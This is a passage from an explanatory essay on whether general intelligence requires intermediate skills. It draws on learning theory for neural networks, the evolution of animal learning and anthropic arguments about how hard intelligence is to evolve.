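| x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Full staircase | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

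The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their ratios mean much. Learning the full staircase takes about a ten-thousandth of the computing time of learning the lone product. One well-placed intermediate term, x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, saves as much at this level of precision. The computing time depends on the size of the largest gap rather than the number of steps.

The reason is the strength of the gradient at the start of training. For a single product of k variables among d inputs, the signal on the weights of the relevant inputs is of order d<sup>−(k−1)/2</sup>, or 1/1,000 for four variables among 100. Detecting a signal of size s through random noise takes roughly 1/s² examples, which is a million here. In the staircase, the term x<sub>1</sub> gives a strong signal at once. After the network has learned x<sub>1</sub>, the term x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> has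 only one unknown variable left, so x<sub>2</sub> becomes easy to find, and so on up to x<sub>4</sub>.

Abbe and colleagues tested this picture with 100 inputs and a sum of four products, which had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing all the variables of the one before. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time the network found the next product. The largest leap in this function is 5, for which the conjecture gives 100<sup>4</sup>, or 10<sup>8</sup>, steps, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for the product of 14 variables alone. Nobody arranged the training examples from easy to hard, and every example had the same kind of label. The network learned the products in order because some parts of the function were easier to detect.

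The lower terms do this only for a learner that can develop new features. Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, need on the order of d<sup>4</sup> examples or features for each function in the table, whether or not it has a staircase.

Much of the theory is still conjecture. The 2023 proofs cover a class of functions whose inputs are drawn from a bell curve, and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with limits on its weights. Abbe and colleagues had earlier proved that about d steps are enough for an idealised two-layer network to learn the staircase, but too few for the lone product. The exponents also depend on the training method. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d<sup>max(leap/2, 1)</sup> examples are enough if the learner goes over them repeatedly. For the lone product, that would be 10,000 examples instead of a million.

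The two targets also differ in their labels. The staircase's labels depend on x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> as well as on the full product, much as the organisms in Avida got energy for simpler functions than EQU. The lower terms speed up learning only if the environment or the designer includes them in what the learner has to get right.

### Labels for every step

A designer who knows how to solve a problem can provide an intermediate signal for every step. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that this makes parity learnable. In their version, half of the inputs are relevant. The training data contain the parities of pairs of relevant inputs, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on until one number is left, which is the answer. With 32 inputs, 16 of them relevant, there are 8 + 4 +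 2 + 1 = 15 labels.

The labels follow the input as a sequence, and the network learns to predict each one from what comes before. During training it sees the correct earlier labels. At test time it uses its own predictions, so an early mistake can make all the later ones wrong. Wies and colleagues show that this adds little error, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. Each step depends on only two earlier items, which is easy to learn however large d is. The number of training steps therefore grows only polynomially with d, whereas full gradient descent without the intermediate labels needs exponentially many.

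The proof concerns a simple recurrent network, but Wies and colleagues saw the same gap in a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model. With 32 inputs and no intermediate labels, the transformer had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. With the labels, it learned the task easily. Language models trained on worked solutions, known as chains of thought, get similar help because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Wies and colleagues cite a result on adding eight-digit numbers, where accuracy was about 35% without intermediate calculations and over 99% with them.

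The main theorem extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A polynomial-size circuit of logic gates can also calculate such a function, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the output of every gate. Yet under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from inputs and final answers alone. This is a stronger claim than the one about parity, which can be learned easily by switching to a different algorithm, Gaussian elimination.

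The theorem is a strong argument that intermediate signals can be necessary, but its proof gives the learner a label for every gate, and anyone who can supply those labels already has a procedure that computes the function. The theorem therefore explains how a learner can learn a skill that a teacher already has, which is different from discovering it. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels would give a similar advantage. They also mention an analysis of reinforcement learning in which rewards for sub-goals reduced the work only in proportion to the number of sub-goals, a much smaller gain than the one they prove.

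### Evolution has the same obstacle

Natural selection uses no gradients, so it might seem free of these difficulties. A model of evolution that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 2009 suggests otherwise. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, sets out its definitions. An organism is a function r that responds to each situation x with 1 or −1. There is also an ideal function f, which gives the best response in every situation. The organism's performance is the average

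E[r(x)f(x)]

which is 1 if it always responds correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Mutation produces variants of r, and selection favours those that perform better. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some scheme of mutation gets close to any function in the class with a feasible number of generations and organisms.

Selection in this model acts only on average performance over many situations, not on which response was right in which situation. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) describes a type of learner with the same limit. The learner makes correlational statistical queries, in which it chooses a test function φ and receives the average of φ(x)f(x), where f is the ideal function, to within some tolerance. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the functions that can evolve in Valiant's model are exactly those that can be learned efficiently with these queries. *Robust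 Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two halves of the proof as separate theorems. The fairly easy half is that a learner with such queries can imitate evolution, because an organism's performance is itself a correlation of this kind. Feldman proved the other half by showing how to turn any learner of this type into an evolutionary algorithm. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* shows that the equivalence also holds if the ideal function drifts over time.

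Neither can feasibly learn parity. By the same argument about perpendicular axes, the squared correlations of one test function with all 2<sup>d</sup> parity functions add up to at most 1. If the tolerance is 0.01, a query can therefore distinguish at most 10,000 parity functions from chance. With 100 inputs there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> parity functions, so ruling them all out would take about 10<sup>26</sup> queries.

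Gradient descent on the squared error has a similar limitation. The correct answers enter the gradient only through the term E[y∇p], which is a set of correlations. A learner that receives these averages with small errors is making correlational queries, and it fails on the same problems as evolution. Abbe and colleagues prove that the number of such queries needed for functions of 1s and −1s grows at least as fast as d<sup>leap</sup>, which matches their conjecture for the computing time of SGD. This bound does not strictly apply to SGD, which sees individual examples rather than only averages. Feldman's equivalence also does not preserve exact exponents, since it only distinguishes feasible learning from infeasible learning.

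The equivalence may also overstate what evolution can do. It shows only that some scheme of mutation would succeed, and the schemes in the proof are designed for that purpose. Real mutations come from copying errors and may do much worse, so the model is more informative about selection's limits than about its abilities.

### What the theorems leave open

How hard parity is to learn depends on how the learner starts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the difficulty comes from choosing the relevant inputs at random. If all inputs are known to matter, a suitable recurrent network can learn the problem. Even when the relevant inputs are random, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) predicted that gradient descent could succeed from carefully chosen initial weights that contain no information about which inputs matter. Wies and colleagues cite later proofs of this for SGD. But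 these networks can be set up to emulate another learning algorithm, so the designer has supplied a method for solving parity in the initial weights. Abbe and colleagues exclude such networks from their conjecture for this reason.

The theorems also make strong assumptions about the data. In the parity problem, each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others, so no single input reveals anything about the answer. Suppose instead that each input is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives it an average of ½. The covariance between the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>, a measure of how far they vary together, is then

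(½)<sup>3</sup> − (½)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.09

while the covariance between the product and an irrelevant input is still zero. Each relevant input now gives a signal of its own, although the function to learn hasn't changed. A teacher could use this by training first on unbalanced inputs and then on balanced ones, which is a simple form of easy-to-hard training. Natural data may be helpful in a similar way without a teacher, since their parts are rarely balanced or independent. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves for one family of input distributions that a gradient-based method can learn functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently.

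Whether general cognition has a staircase of this kind therefore depends partly on the world that supplies the data. We cannot settle this directly by calculating the leap, because its definition requires a function with a known list of terms and a small number of relevant inputs, and we have no such description of what a generally intelligent system computes.

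## How animal and human cognition was assembled

Biologists can reconstruct roughly how one lineage acquired general cognition, even without a full description of it. Brains do not fossilise, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing living species. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* gives three conditions for placing an ability at a point in the family tree. Varied species within a group should have the ability and produce it with the same inherited brain structures. Species outside the group should normally lack it or produce it differently. The ability should also have been useful to the group's earliest members. Because this last condition assumes that each ability was useful when it appeared, a history reconstructed this way can't be independent proof that every intermediate step was useful.

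### Additions to a working animal

*Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes the vertebrate brain as a long series of additions to feedback control, in which an animal acts to remove whatever condition prompted the action. Neurons appeared about 750 to 800 million years ago. Early animals with neurons probably moved at random when they were short of nutrients. Because food is unevenly spread, moving tended to bring them to more of it, which ended the need to move. Later animals had one pattern of movement for feeding and another for travelling when food ran out. Dopamine still governs the switch between the two in worms, molluscs and vertebrates.

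The worm-like ancestor of vertebrates also had a patch of light-sensitive cells that triggered fast swimming when a shadow fell on it. In its descendants the patch split into two eyes, and a shadow on the left made the animal turn right before swimming away. Swimming towards things needed different wiring and a mechanism for one response to suppress the other. An animal near two threats can flee in the average of the two escape directions, but one that heads for the midpoint between two pieces of food misses both. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, have such a mechanism in the midbrain.

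A better sense of smell then let animals judge food before eating it. The brain region responsible for smell grew into the forebrain, which had separate parts for exploiting nearby food and for navigating, as well as the basal ganglia for choosing between actions. Nearly all the basic parts of a mammal's brain existed half a billion years ago. The cerebral cortex expanded much later, from the border between the feeding and navigating regions.

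Each addition in this history extended something that already worked, as we would expect if general intelligence needs intermediate skills. But part of the sequence may reflect how bodies develop. Cisek points out that mutations affecting early stages of an embryo are likely to disrupt later ones, so evolution never tried most of the designs that might have worked well, a restriction engineers don't face. He also doesn't fully explain human thought. He doubts that a separate system for cognition appeared in the last few million years and suggests that feedback control kept extending into social and then abstract matters, but he leaves the details to later work.

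### Open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka trace the growth of learning instead. Their central stage is unlimited associative learning. In associative learning, an animal comes to connect one thing with another, such as a smell with food. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that make such learning open-ended:

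- The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black and yellow object that buzzes.
- It can learn about things for which it has no inborn or previously learned response.
- It can build chains, in which one learned signal becomes the basis for learning another.
- It can connect events that are separated by a gap in time.
- It can quickly revise the value it gives to a thing or an action.

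Twenty features that may each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations, far too many for an animal to have an inborn response to each. Birch and colleagues argue that the five abilities depend on one another in practice. To tell two patterns apart, for example, an animal must keep one in memory while it examines the other.

Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates learn in this open-ended way, along with octopuses and their relatives and some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies. If so, open-ended learning evolved three times, which suggests that the step is not extraordinarily hard for an animal with the right simpler abilities. But the evidence is patchy. Researchers have found the features of open-ended learning in separate experiments, and Birch and colleagues know of no direct test of an animal on several of them at once.

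Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, look for changes in how information flows through a nervous system rather than for new abilities. If an ability was useful when it arose, ordinary selection explains it without a special kind of transition, but selection can't explain the origin of an ability that was useful only for what it later made possible, because evolution doesn't plan ahead. A change in information flow could spread because it did an old job more efficiently, and only later make new abilities possible.

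| Organisation of the nervous system | Example | Likely benefit at the time | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: a diffuse net | Hydra | Faster coordination of a large body than chemicals allow | Simple learning, such as ignoring a repeated stimulus |
| Centralised: a brain passes signals forward to the body | Flatworm | Fewer connections for combining several senses | Learning across senses; complex bodies with limbs |
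| Recurrent: outputs feed back to earlier stages | Insect | The same processing with less tissue | Working memory; linking events separated in time |
| Laminated: many interacting loops in parallel | Bird, mammal | Use of the same information for several purposes | Prediction over several timescales; reuse of old circuits |
| Reflective: the system can represent and alter its own flow of control | Human | More efficient performance of complex tasks | Mental programs; efficient use of symbolic language |

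The two accounts are easier to reconcile than this criticism suggests. Connecting events across a gap in time is one of the five features of unlimited associative learning, and Barron and colleagues explain how feedback makes it possible: a signal that keeps circulating remains available after the stimulus has gone. But their proposal complicates the idea of a stepping stone, because they suggest that some transitions may have given animals no new abilities, only a more efficient way of using old ones. A machine trained on a series of tasks would have no equivalent of such a step unless its training also rewarded efficiency or a designer changed its architecture. Barron and colleagues describe their explanations as speculative accounts of how the transitions could have happened.

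### Breeding better learners

Laboratory selection can directly test a smaller claim, that rewarding one task produces ability at others. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept selected populations for 51 generations under conditions that favoured learning. In each generation, 150 flies from each population spent three hours with two surfaces for laying eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. One surface also contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. The flies then received fresh surfaces without quinine, and the next generation came only from eggs they laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange did not help in the long run.

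The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. A clear response appeared from about generation 15, and within two dozen generations all the selected populations showed it. Control flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had improved an existing ability instead of creating a new one. The selected flies learned faster and still showed some of the response after three hours, while control flies lost most of it within an hour.

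In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki describes a test of whether the improvement carried over to a different task. Flies in a tube smelled one odour while a machine shook them violently, then another odour without shaking, and later chose between the two in a T-shaped maze. The selected flies learned to avoid the dangerous odour substantially better than controls. After repeated training they also remembered it better a day later, although selection had required them to remember for only about six hours. The improvement therefore transferred to a different behaviour and a different kind of punishment. It also transferred to a different kind of learning, because a fly discovers quinine only by landing and tasting it, but is shaken whatever it does. Both tasks still involve linking an odour with something unpleasant, so Kawecki claims only "quite a general aversive learning ability".

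*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that four lines of parasitic wasps also learned significantly better within ten generations of breeding from females that chose the colour they had been trained on. Such fast responses indicate that the populations already contained useful genetic variation. They therefore show how readily selection can strengthen learning, but reveal little about how hard it was for learning to originate.

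Kawecki argues that wild flies haven't evolved better learning, even though it evolves easily, because its drawbacks are too great. When each group's larvae competed against a standard strain for scarce food, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors, but flies selected for learning made up only about 55%. Selected females also lived 15% less long than control females, and selected males 10% less long than control males. Selecting for other traits can also weaken learning. Flies bred to survive on poor food became worse learners, and Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. An ability that would be useful in many situations can therefore remain weak because its benefits in the animal's present environment don't outweigh its drawbacks.

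### When learning pays

The alternating fruits in the fly experiment illustrate a condition that Dunlap and Stephens examined in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). Learning is valuable when the best action changes between generations but an individual's experience reliably predicts what will work during its own life. An inborn response is enough if the best action never changes, and it avoids the drawbacks of learning, while unreliable experience leaves nothing useful to learn. Dunlap and Stephens varied both conditions for populations of fruit flies and found that some kinds of change favoured learning while others selected against it, so environmental variety alone is not enough for learning to evolve.

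Their later experiment, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), suggests that a task can reward learning without producing general ability. They varied how reliably colours and odours predicted quinine. Where odours were reliable and colours were not, selection made the flies better at learning from odour and worse at learning from colour.

Learning also affects how inborn traits evolve. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation it helped an inborn solution evolve, but Kawecki reports effects in both directions in live flies. In every generation, some populations were selected for preferring orange and others for preferring pineapple, with or without a chance to learn from quinine which was better. The chance to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped it up for pineapple. Kawecki suggests that the flies' starting preferences explain the difference. They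 already laid about 57% of their eggs on orange, so flies with a weaker inborn preference for it could catch up through experience, which reduced the advantage of the others. Only 40% went on pineapple. There, experience probably had the most effect on flies that were already close to neutral, increasing their lead over flies that strongly preferred orange. Under Kawecki's hypothesis, learning speeds up evolution only when it benefits the genetically better animals most.

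### Bigger brains and the demands behind them

Breeding animals for larger brains is less specific than breeding them for success at a task. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy* (2013), Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to body size. Large-brained females did better on a test of number learning, but large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The experiment is good evidence that brain size can affect learning, but better performance on one task doesn't show that general ability improved.

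Comparisons between species cover a wider range of brains, but researchers cannot control how those brains evolved. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues gave dozens of species two tests of self-control. In one, animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then gave them a transparent cylinder, and the animals had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Species with larger brains in absolute terms tended to do better. Among primates, a more varied diet also predicted success, but living in larger groups did not.

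That result favours ecological explanations of primate intelligence over social ones. In ecological explanations, flexible behaviour helped primates find varied or scattered food, while in social explanations the main demand was dealing with allies and rivals. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis rests on a relationship between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, and a test with food in a cylinder may not measure the skills that group life requires. Diet and social life are also hard to separate across species, because food affects how many animals can live together. Even a firm correlation with diet wouldn't show whether a varied diet selected for intelligence or intelligent animals could eat more kinds of food.

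### One general ability or many special ones

If evolution produced a general ability, individuals that do well on one cognitive test should tend to do well on others. Human test scores show this pattern, which psychologists summarise with a general factor, *g*. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) argues that there is evidence of a general factor in rodents and primates too, and that learning from others helped general intelligence to evolve. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier and colleagues, 2020) is more sceptical. It combines hundreds of correlations between animals' scores on different tests and finds a low positive average. It also warns that the usual statistical methods can produce a spurious general factor.

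Every member of a species could have a broad learning mechanism even if scores on different tests correlate only weakly. The general factor measures differences between individuals, and these can come from motivation, eyesight or experience with similar tests while the shared mechanism hardly varies. Conversely, scores could correlate without any general intelligence if healthier animals do better on every test. Transfer after selection is more informative about how cognition was assembled, because it shows which abilities change together when evolution acts on one of them.

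Human abilities go well beyond what these tests measure, and Kawecki notes that many of them must be by-products of selection for something else. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes proposes that genetic evolution made people more sociable and attentive to one another and strengthened learning mechanisms that other animals share. In her account, children then build distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation and understanding other minds, through contact with people who already have them.

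On Heyes's view, genes must supply fewer special abilities, but people still need intermediate skills. Many of these skills accumulate in a culture, which gives each child tasks and demonstrations that took earlier people generations to develop. The view is controversial because some of these abilities appear early in life and children everywhere acquire language. Both facts are easier to explain if genes contribute something more specific, although the universality of language is weaker evidence than it seems because all children grow up among speakers.

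### What fits through the genome

By contrast, Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and only a small part from individual learning. The genome has no room to list a brain's connections one by one, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. It must instead carry short, reusable wiring rules, such as a local pattern that repeats across the cortex. Zador suggests that this limit may be an advantage, because compact rules are less likely to fit accidental details of an ancestor's environment and more likely to suit new situations.

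A short rule can produce highly specific behaviour. A spider's genome, for example, contains the instructions for building a web along with everything else the spider needs. So even if the genome is too small to describe an adult's knowledge, it doesn't follow that it describes only a general learner and leaves the rest to experience. The genome's limited size rules out a large store of arbitrary detail, such as the vocabulary of a language, but leaves room for many compact instincts as well as a powerful method of learning.

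### Evolving the starting point

Nativists attribute much of the mind to innate structure, and empiricists attribute it to general learning from experience. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer argues that experiments with neural networks cannot currently settle this dispute, because engineers start with random weights and choose the learning rule by hand, which already assumes a form of empiricism. He proposes an experiment in which simulated evolution selects both the starting weights and the learning rule.

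His example is a species of bird whose young face a series of N predators. A bird that fails to identify one has a probability ε of dying. If f<sub>n</sub> is its chance of failing at the nth encounter, the logarithm of its chance of surviving childhood is

log F = Σ<sub>n</sub> log(1 − ε f<sub>n</sub>)

If each failure has a 1% chance of killing a bird, one that fails 10 times while learning has about a 90% chance of surviving, while one that fails 50 times has about a 61% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours fast learning as well as final skill. Grimmer shows that the sum of these failures matches an objective engineers had already devised for meta-learning.

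He also derives how a lineage would change. If φ is its average genotype and σ² the genetic variance, each generation follows

φ ← φ + σ²∇ log F(φ) + noise

Natural selection is gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, with genetic variance as the step size. The gradient has two parts, one for changes to the starting weights and one for changes to the learning rule. If predators differ from one generation to the next, evolution might still build in edge detection, which is useful against all of them, and leave animals to learn to identify particular predators. Changes to the learning rule can also make cognition more innate, for instance by making some connections hard to alter. The relative size of the two parts therefore doesn't by itself show whether nativists or empiricists are right.

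Grimmer suggests applying the idea to language. Networks would evolve on vast amounts of text and then have to learn an unfamiliar language from about as much as a child hears. He calculates that at 20,000 words a day, an unbroken line of speakers over 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. This comparison overstates how much evolution could learn from those words, because parents don't pass on the words they hear through their genes, and at 25 years a generation the whole period allows only about 4,000 rounds of selection. A network that adjusts its weights after every batch of text can learn far more from the same number of words.

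The proposal is so far a derivation without experimental results. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, genes that vary continuously, and little variation within the group being followed, and the main version keeps the network's architecture fixed. The test is also not neutral about intermediate skills, because someone must choose the simulated world. A world with the same predators in every generation would favour instinct, while one with new predators each generation would favour learning. Since the lineage climbs a gradient, it would also make little progress on a problem like parity, where partial solutions give no survival advantage. Researchers could test whether intermediate skills are needed by evolving the same networks in two worlds that differ only in whether simpler abilities improve survival.

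## Whether environments that produce general intelligence are rare

Human evolution proves that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but not that such environments are common. If most rich environments can produce it, almost any ambitious training programme could succeed with enough computation, but if very few can, researchers have to find out which features of an environment matter.

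### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who proposed the easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses in 2020, considered two properties of a training environment. The first is how much better generally intelligent models perform there than narrow ones. The second is how easily training can reach generally intelligent ones. The local slopes of the loss may lead towards them, or into deep local minima where a model has only specialised skills. The easy-paths hypothesis is that many environments are favourable in both respects, while the hard-paths hypothesis is that few are, even among those that combine many separate tasks.

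General intelligence could be the best solution in almost every environment and still be hard for an optimiser to reach in most of them. Parity is a small-scale example, since a network that computes it gets every answer right but gradient descent rarely finds that network. Ngo assumed optimisers fairly similar to today's, because a perfect one would find the best solution whatever the shape of the landscape. He also assumed models with few built-in biases, so that what they learn depends mainly on their environment.

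Ngo started from the fact that training rewards success at particular tasks. Developers can add tasks, but they can never cover the full range that a general intelligence should handle. They can also use regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Ngo expected regularisation to help, but saw no evidence that it could produce the kind of transfer that lets people do mathematics without having evolved for it.

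Chess, Go and StarCraft, which people once expected to require general intelligence, only partly support the argument. A narrow program can play these games as well as a general one, so training on them does not favour general intelligence. The games show that researchers easily mistake an environment for one that rewards generality, and Ngo reasonably wanted anyone proposing a new environment to explain why their judgement is better. But the games don't show how hard general intelligence is to reach where it does have an advantage. Game-playing methods have also become less narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, while the algorithms behind AlphaGo could also learn excellent chess.

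Ngo listed features of human ancestry that may have helped general intelligence evolve: large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, detection of norm-breakers, nimble fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses. If general intelligence appeared only because all of these came together, designers will have trouble reproducing the combination. But a list of conditions that were present doesn't show which were necessary. Suppose ten conditions matter and an environment has each independently with probability ½. If all ten are necessary, one environment in 1,024 is suitable. If any five are enough, 62% are. In Avida, many different sets of simpler functions led to EQU, and no single simpler function was necessary. Nobody knows whether human intelligence could have evolved in as many ways.

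### Other species with human-sized brains

To remove the physical drawbacks of a large brain, Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without adding weight or requiring energy. The animals' bodies stay the same, only their brains evolve, and humans stay away. Ngo asks whether, after a hundred million years or so, the animals could do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should get that far.

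Ngo expected most animal species to gain more narrow skills without developing general intelligence. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Others can't handle complex tools, and some might soon exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence would bring little benefit.

This thought experiment separates two explanations of why other animals lack human intelligence. Kawecki's work on fruit flies suggests that the drawbacks of learning limit its evolution. Ngo predicts that removing those drawbacks would not be enough, because most ways of life don't reward general intelligence. Nobody can run the experiment to test this prediction. Keeping bodies fixed also makes failure more likely, because real lineages can evolve hands and voices along with their brains. As Ngo acknowledged, success in chimpanzees would be hard to interpret, because they share most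 of their ancestry with humans, and so most of whatever luck that ancestry involved.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The obvious objection to the hard-paths hypothesis is that humans became intelligent without anyone designing their environment. Ngo gave an anthropic answer, one that considers the conditions needed for observers to exist. Observers always find themselves where intelligence arose, however rarely that happens.

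Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two hypotheses. On one, a smooth path of improvement leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. On the other, it develops on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. If O is the observation that intelligence evolved on Earth, Bayes's rule gives

P(easy | O) / P(hard | O) = [P(O | easy) / P(O | hard)] × [P(easy) / P(hard)]

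Anyone who evolved and can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so O is certain on both the easy and the hard hypothesis. The ratio P(O | easy) / P(O | hard) is therefore 1, and observing O doesn't change the odds. If Earth had instead been picked at random, O would be vastly more probable on the easy hypothesis.

This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some suitable class. A rival view adds the self-indication assumption, that people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people or a thousand are created, each in a separate room. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, someone who wakes in a room should think the two outcomes equally likely. If they add the self-indication assumption, they should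 think a thousand people 100 times as likely as ten.

With that addition, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to outweigh any contrary evidence biologists might collect. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same principle leads to near-certainty about other large questions. For example, anyone who gives some positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the principle, but philosophers haven't settled the matter. The anthropic objection is therefore strong only for those who accept the self-sampling assumption without the addition.

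### Evidence that the selection effect leaves standing

Observers will always find that every ability necessary for their intelligence evolved at least once among their own ancestors. An ability need not have evolved elsewhere too, so its repeated appearance is evidence of how easily it evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved complex learning and tool use, as crows and elephants did separately. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these abilities are probably not very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

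The evidence doesn't show how easily human-level intelligence evolves. In slides for a talk, Shulman gave three interpretations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. Reaching it may be a hard step even from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or these animals' shared ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case all its intelligent descendants benefited from the same luck.

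The lack of a second human-level species could be evidence that the final step is hard, but competition from humans could also explain it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-level intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that modern humans then took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. However, competition from humans cannot explain why no animal reached that level earlier.

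The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983, from the timing of evolution on Earth, that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than planets usually stay habitable. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) restates his reasoning. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun may make Earth unfit for complex life in less than another billion. If intelligence typically evolved in much less than four billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because stars and organisms develop by unrelated processes. The remaining possibility is that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and Earth is one of the few exceptions.

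Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, uses this reasoning to estimate how many improbable steps there were. If n such steps must occur in order within a habitable period t<sub>h</sub>, then on the rare planets where all of them occur, the expected time of step m is

t<sub>m</sub> = m t<sub>h</sub> / (n + 1)

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. Setting n/(n + 1) to 0.8 gives four hard steps. Allowing for about 1.5 billion years in which the next step was impossible, for instance because oxygen was still building up, lowers Watson's estimate to two or three. He counts the emergence of humans as one of these hard steps, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues propose instead that there were no hard steps and that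 the environment took a long time to become suitable.

Even if Watson is right, his result has limited relevance to machines. His other candidates are the photosynthesis that produces oxygen and the origin of complex cells, and neither is an obstacle for a computer. Suitable training environments could therefore be common even if intelligent life is extremely rare among planets. Only the difficulty of the steps after the first nervous systems matters much here. The model is reassuring in one way, because Shulman and Bostrom infer from it that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

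One step could still be enormously hard, and its timing wouldn't reveal this. Shulman and Bostrom use a comparison from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. For them, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours takes about as long as one that normally takes ten, typically a fraction of an hour. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years.

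### The replies in 2020

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that environments weren't holding AI back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator. Researchers had plenty of Atari games, but some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained difficult. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 without completing a single pass through all the text it had collected. Ngo replied that better environments might still bring much faster progress. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computation and algorithms ten years ahead of their time.

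Gwern's examples are about what limited research in 2020, while Ngo's claim was mainly about later decades, so both could be right. AI companies have since begun paying for purpose-built training environments, which at least suggests they don't consider existing ones sufficient.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that language posed a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, but that a machine avoids it by starting with human text. He saw the same problem in abilities suited to a technological society, which bring little advantage before such a society exists. Ngo accepted the point and edited his essay, but he thought training on text alone might not produce general reasoning.

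The underlying disagreement was about where GPT-3's weaknesses came from. Byrnes blamed its architecture and expected that a better learning algorithm, trained on the same text, could become generally intelligent. Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that GPT-3's inability to reason, if real, was evidence that predicting text doesn't require reasoning. Shah added that larger models of the same kind might be able to reason. One could test the two explanations by changing either the algorithm or the training text while keeping the other fixed. Later progress doesn't provide a clean test, because developers have changed model size, algorithms and training tasks together.

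A central reason for Shah's relatively long forecasts had been that he found hard paths plausible. He shortened his forecasts because GPT-3 was more general than he had expected. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment matters less than he had thought.

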